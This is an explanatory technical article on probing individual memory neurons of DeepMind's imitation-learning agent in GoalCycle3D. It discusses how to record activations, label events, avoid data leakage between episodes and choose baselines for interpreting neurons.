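# Interpreting individual neurons that encode social information and goal states in a trained reinforcement learning agent

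## The agent, its memory and what counts as a neuron

In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind described an AI agent that had learned to follow an expert through a simulated 3D world and to repeat the expert's route once the expert had gone. In the agent's memory they found one neuron, which they named the social neuron, whose activity indicated whether the expert was present. The activity of another, which they named the goal neuron, rose when the agent entered a goal and stayed high until it left.

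The team released the work as a preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). In the journal version, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Nature Communications, 2023), Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues call the neurons "strikingly interpretable". How much the neurons reveal about the agent depends on the task it had learned and on which of its many internal numbers the team chose to read.

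### Learning to act on partial information

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. Time runs in discrete steps. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a number and is often zero. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, and training changes the policy so as to raise the expected sum of future rewards:

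V(s₀) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

V is the value of starting in state s₀, E is the average over chance, and r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward slightly for every step of delay. The team reports a γ of 0.99387 in the supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* (2023). At that value, a reward 113 steps away counts for about half as much as an immediate one.

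In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy. The network alternates multiplications and additions with simple nonlinear functions, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers it multiplies by. DeepMind used an algorithm called maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO). It samples a hundred candidate actions in a given situation, scores each with a learned estimate of long-run reward, and makes the policy more likely to choose those that score well.

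An embodied agent acts through a body, in this case a simulated avatar that has a position and momentum and senses the world from that position. At every timestep, the DeepMind agent outputs five numbers between −1 and 1, which control moving forwards or back, moving sideways, turning, tilting up or down, and jumping or crouching.

An environment is partially observed when the agent's current observation leaves out something that matters for choosing well. This is true for the DeepMind agent because obstacles block its view, the expert comes and goes, and nothing in the scene shows the order in which it must visit the goals. Two moments can look identical through its sensors even though the expert has just shown that blue follows red in one and that green follows red in the other. A policy that depends only on the current observation must act the same way both times. To do better, the agent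 has to remember something from the past.

Partial observation also explains why the agent benefits from watching the expert. The team argues that if the observation contained the complete state of the world, it would already include everything that determines the reward. Because the expert's behaviour does not alter that reward, it would add nothing to the estimated value of any action, and an agent that kept a separate estimate for every state would have no reason to learn from the expert. When the agent cannot observe the order of the goals, the expert is the easiest source of that information, so the agent gains by registering whether the expert is present.

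Bhoopchand and colleagues tested whether the agent needs memory by replacing its memory with a feedforward network of the same size, which keeps nothing from one step to the next, and training the agent from scratch. The resulting agents scored zero on average across ten training runs with different random seeds.

### Neurons, activations and the LSTM

A neuron in an artificial network is one number in a hidden layer or in the memory, and the network recomputes it at every timestep. Its value at a given timestep is its activation. The network's weights stop changing when training ends, so anything the agent learns about a new world during an episode, such as the order of the goals, must be stored in its activations. A recurrent network passes some of these activations from each timestep to the next, and the ones it passes on make up its hidden state.

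The DeepMind agent's memory is a recurrent network of a common type, the long short-term memory or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in the 1990s. *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023), a tutorial, sets out its equations in full. For each of its slots the LSTM keeps two numbers, a cell state c and an output h. Three gates control the traffic between them. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the new input x and the previous outputs:

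gate(t) = σ( W·h(t−1) + U·x(t) + b )

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. W, U and b are weights, and the forget gate f, the input gate i and the output gate o each have their own. A fourth quantity, the candidate g, has the same form but uses the function tanh, which squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1. The update is then:

c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

h(t) = o(t) × tanh( c(t) )

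The network keeps a fraction f of the old cell state, adds a fraction i of the new candidate, and outputs a fraction o of the tanh of the result. For example, if a slot has a cell state of 2.0, a forget gate of 0.95, an input gate of 0.1 and a candidate of −0.5, its new cell state is 1.9 − 0.05 = 1.85. The output is then 0.86 with an output gate of 0.9 but 0.095 with an output gate of 0.1, although the cell state is the same in both cases.

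The two numbers also change at different speeds. *A Way out of the Odyssey* (2016), an analysis of LSTM variants, calls c the "slow" state, which retains part of its value through the forget gate, and h the "fast" state, which the network recomputes at every step. The closer the forget gate stays to 1, the more slowly c can change. After 900 steps, a gate that stays at 0.99 leaves about 0.01 per cent of the original value, while one that stays at 0.999 leaves 41 per cent.

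DeepMind analyzed h, the 512 outputs of the agent's LSTM, and called them the "belief"; this report calls them the belief state. The name comes from the theory of partial observation, where a belief is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. The 512 outputs are activations between −1 and 1 and do not form such a distribution. In DeepMind's findings, "neuron" means one of these outputs.

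Searching these outputs makes sense because the parts of the network that compute the agent's actions have no other access to its memory. However, the search skips the 512 cell states. A cell state can hold information for hundreds of steps while its output gate is nearly closed, and during that time the information barely shows in h. The order of the goals, which the agent must remember as it runs from one to the next, might be stored this way.

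The practice of interpreting neurons one at a time comes from neuroscience. Electrophysiologists record single cells while an animal behaves and look for cells whose firing correlates with what is happening. For *Hippocampal representation during collective spatial behaviour in bats*, researchers let groups of bats fly freely and sorted 57,806 flights by 13 bats into those that ended close to another bat, about half of them, and those that did not. Many neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, fired differently on the two kinds of flight, although the bats' movements did not differ systematically.

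The DeepMind search uses the same approach under easier conditions. A researcher can record all 512 neurons of the belief state exactly and at the same time, for as many episodes as the computer can run, whereas an electrode picks up only the cells near its tip. The vocabulary of neuroscience fits less well, because a brain cell either spikes or stays silent, while an activation is a signed number and −0.4 is as much of a signal as 0.4. The DeepMind team uses "fires" and "spikes" to mean that a neuron's activation moves sharply away from its usual level.

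### GoalCycle3D

The agent acts in GoalCycle3D, a set of tasks that the team built in the Unity game engine. Each task takes place in a square arena between 16 and 37 metres wide, with bumpy ground, obstacles to walk around or jump over, and several large coloured spheres that serve as goals. A player scores by entering the spheres in the right cyclic order. The program picks the order and the positions of the spheres at random for each episode and does not show the agent the order.

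The first sphere a player enters always earns +1, as does each later sphere entered in the correct order. Entering a wrong sphere earns -1, and the player must then continue as if that sphere were the first. Going back into the sphere just left earns 0. Players can follow the cycle in either direction, so every task has two equally good solutions.

With n spheres there are (n−1)! possible cycles, which is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n−1. Two of them earn a reward, so a player who guesses has a 2/(n−1)! chance of being right. For five spheres that is 2/24, or 1 in 12. Going step by step gives the same result. Two of the other four spheres are neighbours of the first on the cycle, and moving to either one fixes the direction. After that, one of the three remaining spheres is right, then one of two, and the last is forced, so the chance is 2/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. With four spheres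 the chance is 1 in 3, and with six it is 1 in 60.

Wrong guesses lose points, which makes learning without an expert very hard. Agents the team trained this way never discovered the cyclic structure through MPO's exploration, and they learned to avoid the spheres.

In training, the expert is a scripted bot that knows the order and follows it. For testing, a team member who knew the order also played each task, and the program replayed the recorded path as a human expert. Only one person supplied these recordings, so the results provide little evidence of how the agent would cope with people in general.

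### What the agent senses and how it trained

The agent perceives its surroundings through simulated LIDAR, a 14 × 14 grid of rays that spreads from its body in all directions. Each ray stops at the first thing it hits and returns nine numbers: five for the type of object (two sorts of obstacle, goal, avatar or terrain), one for the distance, and three for the colour if the object is a goal. Around the horizon the rays are roughly 26 degrees apart, so at a distance of ten metres the gaps between them are more than four metres wide. An expert in open ground can presumably slip between two rays, and an obstacle can hide it completely. The agent therefore needs some memory, as well as its current observation, to maintain a steady signal that the expert is present.

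The network also receives the reward from the previous step, which lets the agent learn from its own visits whether a guess was right. This makes any neuron that seems to track goals harder to interpret, since it might be tracking reward instead.

A multi-layer encoder condenses the LIDAR readings and the reward into a shorter list of numbers, which it passes to the LSTM. Three small networks, called heads, take the belief state as input. The policy head computes the action, the value head estimates future reward for MPO, and a prediction head is used for the attention loss. An episode lasts 1,800 steps, and the agent's memory resets at the start of each one.

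Expert dropout, which hides the expert from the agent for part of an episode, is one of two parts of training that bear directly on the social neuron. In the version used in training, the expert switches between visible and hidden with a fixed probability p at every timestep. Values of p ranged from 2/1800 to 40/1800, so the average stretch between switches ranged from 900 steps down to 45. An agent that can only follow gets little reward while the expert is hidden, so dropout encourages the agent to remember. Agents that trained with the expert always in view learned to follow it well, but they could not keep solving the task after it left.

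The other ingredient is the attention loss, an extra training objective that has nothing to do with the attention layers of transformers. During training only, the simulator supplies the true position of the nearest co-player relative to the agent, as three coordinates. The prediction head takes the belief state and the agent's current action, passes them through layers of 32 and 64 neurons, and outputs its own estimate of those coordinates at the current timestep. The loss is the sum of the absolute errors:

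attention loss = |x̂ − x| + |ŷ − y| + |ẑ − z|

Letters with a hat are the estimates. Training minimises this attention loss together with the MPO loss, with the attention loss weighted 10 times as heavily. The attention loss is zero when the agent is alone, for instance during dropout. The team also tried having the head predict past or future positions, and reports in the preprint that predicting the present position worked best and that a higher weight on the attention loss made agents pay more attention to the expert. The network never receives the true position as an input, so after training the agent relies on LIDAR alone.

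The attention loss does not directly reward a yes-or-no signal of the expert's presence, and it does not apply while the expert is hidden. But a network can hardly estimate a co-player's position without detecting that one is present. The social neuron, which tracks the expert's presence, is therefore less surprising in this agent than it would be in one trained on reward alone. Agents trained without the attention loss scored zero, even with an expert in the arena to copy.

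The last component, automatic domain randomisation, adjusts the difficulty of training. It controls seven settings, including arena size, obstacle density, bot speed and dropout probability, and widens their ranges when the agent performs well and narrows them when it performs poorly. The full method is called MEDAL-ADR, for memory, expert, dropout, attention loss and automatic domain randomisation. MEDAL omits the domain randomisation, and MED also omits the attention loss. The MEDAL-ADR run took more than 300 hours at about four million agent steps an hour.

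### Scoring what passes from expert to agent

To tell an agent that copies from one that merely does well, the team defined a score for cultural transmission, or CT. It compares the agent's results in three versions of the same task:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo) / E

E is the expert's score over the episode. A_full is the agent's score with the expert present throughout, A_solo is its score with no expert, and A_half is its score when the expert leaves at the midpoint.

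If the expert scores 20, an agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores 20 with the expert, 0 alone and 10 in the half-and-half episode, so its CT is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. An agent that also remembers the route scores 20 in the half-and-half episode, and its CT is 1. An agent that ignores the expert scores about the same in all three episodes, so its CT is near 0.

Both an incompetent agent and a very good one can have a CT near 0. Both cases occurred in a single training run on a simple game with four spheres in a small empty arena. CT started near 0 while the agent learned to move, rose to 0.75 as it learned to follow, and approached 1 as it learned to remember. It then fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to work out the order by experiment and no longer needed the bot. Intermediate values are ambiguous too. An agent that scores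 16 with the expert, 14 in the half-and-half episode and 0 alone also has a CT of 0.75, though it follows less well than the perfect follower and remembers better. MEDAL-ADR reached 0.85 on test tasks with a recorded human expert and four spheres, a number not included in its training.

Every task has two solutions, so the team could run a sharper test, borrowed from studies of imitation in animals. The expert bot demonstrated the cycle in one direction or the other, and the team recorded which way the agent went. In 1,000 trials, every complete cycle the agent made ran in the demonstrated direction. In a further test, the bot demonstrated a wrong route and then vanished, and the agent went on repeating that route and losing points.

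### Three claims about a neuron

These results show that information from the expert reaches the agent's later actions, but not which of the 512 numbers carry it. Saying that a neuron "encodes the expert's presence" could mean that the neuron contains this information, that the agent uses the neuron, or that the neuron represents only the expert's presence. Each of these can be true when the next is false.

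A neuron contains information about the expert's presence if someone who knew only the neuron's activation could tell, better than by guessing, whether the expert was there. In a plot from DeepMind's announcement of *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the activation of a social neuron stays around 0 while the expert is present and settles near 0.15 after it leaves. That difference is enough to make the neuron informative, and a neuron whose activation rises when the expert leaves is as informative as one whose activation rises when the expert arrives. The team found such neurons by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the expert's presence from recorded belief states.

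The agent uses a neuron if changing the neuron's activation changes what the agent does, in the way the neuron's interpretation predicts. Holding the social neuron at its expert-absent value while the expert is in plain view should make an agent that uses it stop following and steer from memory. A neuron can also carry information that the agent doesn't use. An LSTM output affects behaviour through the heads that compute the action and through the gates, which receive it at the next timestep. If the weights on both routes are tiny, an outside observer can read the signal even though it has almost no effect on what the agent does. Bhoopchand and colleagues replaced the social neuron's activations with random values and called this a causal intervention, but they did so in the recorded data given to the probe. The result shows which neurons the probe relies on and leaves open whether the agent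 uses them. Their statement that the neurons have "specialised roles required for solving a new task online" therefore goes further than this evidence.

The claim that a neuron represents only one thing is the hardest of the three to support, because it requires showing that the neuron doesn't respond to anything else. When the expert is absent, the agent is also steering by memory, and if the expert always left halfway, the episode would also be in its second half. A neuron that seems to encode the expert's absence could be responding to either of these instead. Brain recordings also give no reason to expect every neuron to represent only one thing. Neuroscientists recorded single neurons in 15 patients who, before brain surgery, listened to short stories about what other people believed. According to the Harvard Gazette's *The neurons that hold our hidden thoughts*, some cells responded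 only when the patient judged another person's belief to be false, while others may serve more than social reasoning.

The DeepMind team describes the goal neuron in three ways, which shows how hard it can be to give a neuron a single meaning. Bhoopchand and colleagues write that it captures the periodicity of the task, and also that it is active while the agent is inside a goal. In the preprint, the team suggests that it anticipates reward. All three descriptions predict much the same trace on a successful lap, because an agent that keeps to the cycle enters goals at regular intervals and earns a point each time. Their predictions differ when something goes wrong, for instance when the agent steps back into the sphere it has just left and earns nothing.

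## Recording the memory and labelling what happened

To learn what a neuron responds to, a researcher first needs a table that pairs the agent's activations at each timestep with facts about the world at that moment. Bhoopchand and colleagues ran a trained agent for 200 episodes with its weights frozen. At every timestep they saved the 512 numbers of the belief state and a yes-or-no label for whether the expert was present. The weights have to stay fixed because a neuron's role could otherwise change during the recording.

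If every episode ran the full 1,800 steps, the table has 200 × 1,800 = 360,000 rows. That makes about 184 million activations, or 0.74 gigabytes at four bytes each. This is small enough that a researcher can save much more than the belief state, including other layers, the agent's observations and any label that might matter later.

### Which layer to record

The encoder of the DeepMind agent ends in layers of 256 neurons, which depend only on the current LIDAR readings and the previous reward, so they can respond to an avatar in view but not to one that just stepped behind an obstacle. The LSTM's cell state and output both carry information from earlier steps. The heads come last, and signals about the expert are harder to separate from signals about the agent's own movement in layers closer to the action.

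The memory is the natural place to look for facts that persist over time. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) studied agents that find their way to an object or a point in a room. They recorded from the agents' gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM with a single state, rather than the image encoder, because they wanted representations that change as the agent moves through the scene.

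Researchers who study LSTMs differ on whether to record the outputs, the cell states or both. DeepMind recorded only the outputs. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, recorded only the cell states of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They recorded each of the agent's three memory layers separately and found the information they were looking for in all three. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, recorded both the outputs and the cell states, 3,072 numbers in all, from agents that can sense only their own motion. Recording both is safer, since the outputs alone can miss information in the cell state.

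### Which episodes to run

Dwivedi and colleagues found that skilled navigators take similar routes every time and seldom collide or revisit a place, so the events of interest hardly occur. They therefore replayed routes that people had walked, with deliberate collisions and mistakes, and recorded each agent's memory along the way. Every agent received the same routes, which made the agents easy to compare. However, the agents did not choose these actions, so their memory may enter states that never arise when they act for themselves.

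In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) had a trained agent take a random action one time in five. In GoalCycle3D, removing the expert is an easier way to get mistakes. An agent on its own enters wrong spheres and re-enters old ones, and these are the events that distinguish the competing descriptions of the goal neuron.

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* ran all its analyses on task seeds held out of training, so the agent could not have memorised the arenas.

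### Which labels to take

Labels are cheap in a simulator. Anand and colleagues had to dig them out of 22 Atari games, using annotated listings of the programs to work out which of the console's 128 bytes of memory held, say, the position of a ball. The GoalCycle3D program already holds the state of the whole world, and a useful set of labels would be:

| Label | How to compute it | What it tends to move with |
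|---|---|---|
| Expert present | The dropout setting at that step | Time in episode, rate of reward |
| Expert in view | Whether any LIDAR ray hits an avatar | Expert present |
| Distance to expert | Length of the relative position; blank while the expert is hidden | Own speed |
| Inside a goal | Whether the agent is within a sphere's radius of its centre | Last reward |
| Last reward | −1, 0 or +1 | Entry into a goal |
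| Time in episode | Step number, 1 to 1,800 | Expert present |
| Own speed | Distance moved since the previous step | Distance to expert |

The labels in the first two rows differ whenever the expert is in the arena but an obstacle blocks the rays. A neuron that keeps following the first label at those moments depends on memory, while one that follows the second may only be relaying the current sensor input.

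Each label also has to be matched to the right activation. To find out whether their agent registered collisions, Wijmans and colleagues paired each action with the memory one step later, when it could first reflect the outcome. Reward labels for the DeepMind agent need the same one-step shift.

Some labels can be assigned only after the episode ends, because they depend on what the agent does later. Bush and colleagues, for example, labelled each square of the board with the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if it would not. A label for the next sphere the agent will enter would work the same way.

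### Keeping labels from moving together

If the expert always left halfway through the episode, a neuron that signals the expert's presence would look the same as one that tracks elapsed time. Bhoopchand and colleagues randomised both the goals and when the expert left in their recordings.

Randomizing when the expert leaves weakens the link between its presence and elapsed time but does not remove it. Suppose the expert is present at the start of every episode and leaves once, at a uniformly random time. After a fraction u of the episode, the chance that it is still there is 1 − u. The best guess from elapsed time alone is therefore "present" in the first half and "absent" in the second. Averaged over the episode, this guess is right 75 per cent of the time, so a neuron that only counts steps would predict the expert's presence with that accuracy.

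The dropout used in training does better, because the expert can come back. If it starts out visible and switches with probability p at each step, the chance that it is visible after t steps is

½ + ½ (1 − 2p)^t

With p at 20/1800, this falls to 50.6 per cent after 200 steps, and from then on elapsed time is almost no help in predicting whether the expert is present. The expert also returns in episodes of this kind, so a researcher can check whether the neuron then goes back to its old level.

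Randomisation cannot remove correlations caused by the agent's own behaviour. For example, an agent may move faster and earn more reward while it follows, so the researcher also has to record speed and reward and compare rows in which both are equal.

*Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a dispute over decoding EEG, the electrical activity recorded at the scalp. One team recorded EEG while people looked at pictures from 40 classes, and a classifier identified the class with 82.9 per cent accuracy. But the team had shown each class in a single block, so each class also had its own stretch of time. When a second team mixed the classes at random, accuracy fell to 2.5 per cent, the level expected from guessing. The first team replied that rapid mixing may tire viewers and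 weaken their responses.

### Splitting the data by episode

A probe is scored on rows it was not trained on. Bhoopchand and colleagues shuffled their data and used 70 per cent for training, up to 252,000 rows, and 30 per cent for testing. They do not say whether they kept whole episodes together. If they shuffled single timesteps, about 91 per cent of test rows (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) had at least one neighbouring timestep in the training set, and the two rows would be nearly identical because a recurrent memory usually changes little in one step.

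A small example shows the damage. Imagine a neuron that has nothing to do with the expert. It settles at an arbitrary level in each episode and stays there, and the expert is either present or absent throughout. The probe finds the training row with the closest activation and copies its label. After a shuffle by timestep, every test row has training rows from its own episode at the same level, so the probe is always right. Now hold out one episode at a time:

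| Episode | Neuron's level | Expert | Closest level in another episode | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | Present | 0.35 | Absent (wrong) |
| 2 | −0.60 | Present | −0.45 | Present (right) |
| 3 | 0.80 | Absent | 0.35 | Absent (right) |
| 4 | 0.35 | Absent | 0.20 | Present (wrong) |
| 5 | −0.45 | Present | −0.60 | Present (right) |
| 6 | −0.10 | Absent | 0.20 | Present (wrong) |

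The score drops from 100 per cent to 50, which is what a useless neuron deserves.

Xu and colleagues ran a real version of this with watermelons. They recorded EEG from ten of them for over an hour each and labelled the recordings as if the melons had been listening to one of two speakers. With samples split at random, a small network picked the "attended" speaker 82.74 per cent of the time, which can't be due to fatigue in a melon. When the team held out whole stretches of recording, the network scored 49.97 per cent.

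Shuffling does not always inflate accuracy by much. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for a method that measures brain activity with light, compared shuffled trials with consecutive blocks on 23 tasks. Mean accuracy was 59.9 per cent with shuffled trials and 58.6 per cent with blocks, and two tasks accounted for most of the difference. The effect has to be measured for each dataset, and it is likely to appear in a memory built to hold its values for hundreds of steps. But the DeepMind probe puts more than 90 per cent of its weight on a few neurons, which can store much less information identifying each episode than all 512 can. Leakage may have raised the reported accuracy, but it probably did not create the social neuron.

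In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), an early probe for predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer scored 84.5 per cent on a flawed split. Each pair of replies supplied two rows, one the exact negative of the other, and many pairs had rows in both the training and test sets. The rule that follows is to split by whatever generates the rows, then count the units that appear in both sets to confirm there are none. For the DeepMind data the unit is the episode, giving 140 for training and 60 for testing. Bush and colleagues also tested on different puzzles, with 3,000 episodes for training and 1,000 for testing.

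Agents that run without resets have no episodes to use for splitting the data into training and test sets. Neuroscientists face the same problem with long recordings. For one of its sets of tasks, *BrainWideBench* (2026) cuts each session into five-minute blocks with 20-second gaps between them. Longer blocks leak less information between the training and test sets, but they make the test harder because the signals drift over the session.

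### What to compare a score with

The lowest bar is the score for always giving the commoner label. If an agent spends a tenth of its time inside goals, a probe that always answers "outside" is 90 per cent accurate. Bush and colleagues ran into this because, on many boards, "never" is the correct label for a large share of the squares. They scored their probes with macro F1 instead. For each label,

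F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For each label, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores. The probe that always answers "outside" gets an F1 of 0.95 for that label and 0 for "inside", so its macro F1 is 0.47.

A second probe, trained on the raw observation, shows whether the memory adds anything to the current sensor readings. For the DeepMind agent, the raw observation is 14 × 14 × 9 = 1,764 LIDAR numbers plus the previous reward. One of the nine numbers on each ray marks an avatar, so a linear probe can detect a visible expert by checking whether the 196 markers add up to at least one. Only the rows where the expert is present but no ray touches it test memory. Bhoopchand and colleagues do not describe a comparison with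 a raw-observation probe. Their control uses random activations, which gives the score for a probe with no information but does not show how well a probe would do with the sensors alone.

The two probes should be the same kind and size, because a larger probe can compute part of the answer itself. When Bush and colleagues let their probes read a 3 × 3 patch of squares instead of one square, the probe on the raw board improved a great deal, but the probe on the cell state barely changed.

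The comparison is easiest to interpret when the experimenter controls what the sensors leave out. Wijmans and colleagues' agents have no collision sensor, and their current position alone does not reveal whether the last step hit a wall. A linear probe on the memory detected collisions with 98 per cent accuracy on held-out data. The team compares this with 50 per cent for random guessing, which is the right baseline only if collisions make up half the rows. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), each agent sees its own state, one of three, only at the first step. A probe on its memory still identified that state perfectly at all ten steps. The probe's accuracy for the partner's state rose from 33 per cent (chance) to 99.9 per cent after two rounds of messages.

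The last baseline is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe, whose score should fall to what it would get by always guessing the more common label. Shuffling single timesteps makes this test too easy to pass, because it breaks up the long runs of "present" and "absent" that a slowly changing neuron can match by chance. It is better to give each episode the whole label sequence of another episode. If the probe still scores well when the data are split by timestep, information is leaking between the training and test sets. If it still scores well when they are split by episode, it is probably using the time elapsed in the episode, which alone can give up to 75 per cent accuracy when the expert leaves once at a random moment. *LITcoder* (2025), a software library for modelling brain scans, includes a related check that feeds the model artificial signals whose only structure is that neighbouring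 samples are similar.

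## Finding neurons that track another agent

Bhoopchand and colleagues trained a probe to predict the expert's presence from a single timestep of input. To find the social neuron, they looked at which of the 512 neurons the probe relied on.

### A probe with one weight per neuron

The probe has two layers. The first multiplies each neuron's activation hᵢ by a weight aᵢ, which stays the same at every timestep. The 512 weights are positive and sum to one, so each is a share of the total. The team calls this list of shares an attention map, which has nothing to do with the attention loss. A linear layer then turns the 512 weighted activations into two scores, one for "present" and one for "absent", and the higher score wins. The difference between the scores is:

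score(present) − score(absent) = a₁v₁h₁ + a₂v₂h₂ + … + a₅₁₂v₅₁₂h₅₁₂ + b

Here vᵢ is the difference between the linear layer's two weights for neuron i, and b is a constant. The probe outputs "present" when the sum is positive. Training adjusts a, v and b.

If the probe spread its attention evenly across all 512 neurons, each would get a share of about 0.002. The team called a neuron social if its share exceeded 0.05, about 26 times that. At most 19 neurons can meet this threshold, because twenty shares above 0.05 would add up to more than one. In both MEDAL and MEDAL-ADR, the social neurons together held over 90 per cent of the total, so the other neurons, at least 493 of them, averaged at most about 0.0002 each. When the team sorted all 512 neurons by share, a wide gap separated the social neurons from the rest, so a somewhat lower threshold would probably have picked the same ones.

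The published article defines the social neuron as the one with the largest share and plots only that one. That neuron belongs to a small group above the threshold, all of which the supplement counts and refers to in the plural.

A neuron with a large share can still have little influence on the answer, because the linear layer also gives each neuron a weight, v. Suppose neuron A has a share of 0.40 and a v of 1, and its activation changes by 0.15 when the expert leaves, which changes the sum by 0.06. Neuron B has a share of only 0.02, but its v is 10 and its activation changes by 1.0, so it changes the sum by 0.2. B's effect is more than three times as large, yet only A counts as social. Ranking the neurons by |aᵢvᵢ| times the spread of hᵢ would avoid this problem.

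This kind of probe also tends to rely on a few neurons even when many carry the same information. During training, the update to vᵢ is proportional to aᵢ, and the update to aᵢ grows with vᵢ, so a neuron that gets ahead early tends to pull further ahead. The 90 per cent figure therefore describes the probe, and the information may be spread much more widely across the memory.

### Four versions of the test data

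The team scored the trained probe on the held-out rows four times:

| Test rows | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Intact | How well the probe predicts the expert's presence |
| Social neurons randomised | Whether the probe can manage without them |
| All other neurons randomised | Whether the social neurons are enough |
| Everything randomised | The score with no information at all |

The random values came from a normal distribution fitted to each neuron's activations in the training data. For a neuron whose activation is usually near either 0 or 0.15, that distribution peaks around 0.075, a value the neuron seldom takes. Replacing the activations with these values still removes their dependence on the expert.

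The team did this for MEDAL-ADR, MEDAL, and MED, the agent trained without the attention loss (MED-- in the team's notation). *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* shows the accuracies only as bars in a chart, but describes them as low for MED, where no neuron passed the threshold, and high for the other two agents, whose social neurons could predict the expert's presence on their own.

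The probe's accuracy when all its inputs are randomised depends on how often the expert is present. If the expert is present in a fraction p of the rows, and the probe predicts "present" for a fraction q of the randomised inputs, its expected accuracy is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This is 50 per cent when p and q are both 0.5, but 68 per cent when both are 0.8.

Randomising only the social neurons was almost certain to lower this probe's performance, because they receive over 90 per cent of its attention. The drop therefore doesn't show whether the rest of the memory also carries the information. A new probe trained without the social neurons would show whether it does.

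Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, looked for neurons that distinguish AI-written from human text in BERT, a language model from 2018. For each of six text generators, their search repeatedly selected a set of 45 to 62 neurons out of 9,216. A probe limited to such a set was 86.5 to 97.2 per cent accurate, compared with 90.5 to 98.8 per cent for a probe that used all the neurons. When they replaced the selected neurons' activations with their averages in the full probe, accuracy fell by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the six generators. In those five cases, the selected neurons were nearly enough for a probe to work but were not necessary, and the same may be true of DeepMind's social neurons.

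The team repeated the analysis with ten seeds and interprets the small error bars as broad agreement about which neurons encode social information. But the error bars show variation in accuracy, and ten probes could score the same while relying on ten different sets of neurons. Measuring agreement requires comparing the sets, for example with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number of distinct neurons in the two sets combined. If one run picks neurons 12, 40 and 301 and another picks 12, 40 and 377, the index is 2/4 = 0.5. The team also doesn't state whether the seeds vary the probe or the agent. If they vary the agent, the sets can't be compared by neuron number, because neuron 12 in one agent has no particular relation to neuron 12 in another.

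### Scoring neurons one at a time

A simpler search skips the probe and scores each neuron by itself, usually by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). For a single neuron, the AUC is the chance that its activation is higher at a random timestep with the expert present than at a random timestep without the expert. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a study of probes in language models, defines the AUC in terms of pairs of examples and uses it because it does not depend on the threshold between "yes" and "no".

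In an example with eight timesteps, the neuron's activations are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 at the four with the expert present, and −0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.6 at the four without. Pairing each "present" value with each "absent" value gives 16 pairs. The values 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 are each higher than all four "absent" values, which gives 12 pairs, and 0.2 is higher than all but 0.3, which gives three more. The "present" value is higher in 15 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94.

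With 360,000 rows there are far too many pairs to go through, but sorting gives the same answer. Rank all the activations from lowest to highest and add up the ranks of the "present" ones. If n rows are "present" and m are "absent":

AUC = (sum of ranks − n(n + 1)/2) / (n × m)

In the example, the "present" values have ranks 4, 6, 7 and 8, which add up to 25, and (25 − 10)/16 is again 15/16.

A neuron that gives no information about whether the expert is present has an AUC of 0.5. A neuron whose activation falls when the expert arrives has an AUC below 0.5, so the search should rank neurons by distance from 0.5. Multiplying a neuron's activations by ten leaves its AUC unchanged, so a neuron can rank highly even if its activation changes little. The activation of the social neuron in DeepMind's plot differs by only about 0.15 between when the expert is present and when it is absent, but its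 AUC will be close to 0 or 1 if its moment-to-moment noise is much smaller than that.

The AUC misses neurons whose distance from zero, rather than sign, shows whether the expert is present. Suppose a neuron's activations are 0.1, 0.05, 0 and −0.1 with the expert present and 0.6, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.6 with the expert absent. Each "present" value is higher than exactly two of the "absent" ones, so the AUC is 8/16 = 0.5, even though the absolute values separate the two cases perfectly. Computing the AUC on absolute activations as well catches such neurons.

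Scoring neurons individually also helps catch a mistake that can come from relying on probe weights. Suppose neuron A's activation is the sum of the agent's speed, which is equally often −0.4, 0 or 0.4 in arbitrary units, and a signal that is 0.2 when the expert is present and 0 when it isn't. Neuron B's activation is the speed alone. A has an AUC of only 6/9 = 0.67 for detecting the expert, because the speed varies more than the signal, and B has an AUC of 0.5. But A minus B equals the signal exactly, so it separates the two cases perfectly. A good probe will therefore give B as much weight as A, with the opposite sign, and someone searching by weight would label B a social neuron, though it has no information about the expert.

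*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which proposes a different way to read neurons, lists as one limit of ordinary probes that they give a direction and an accuracy but do not identify the neurons that carry the property. Multiplying a profile of how each neuron responds by the inverse covariance of the activations turns it into a probe direction, and this multiplication gives B its weight. DeepMind's top neurons are probably not like B, since the team plotted their activations and saw a sharp change in sign or size when the expert left. However, each plot shows a single episode, and an AUC over all the test rows would settle the question.

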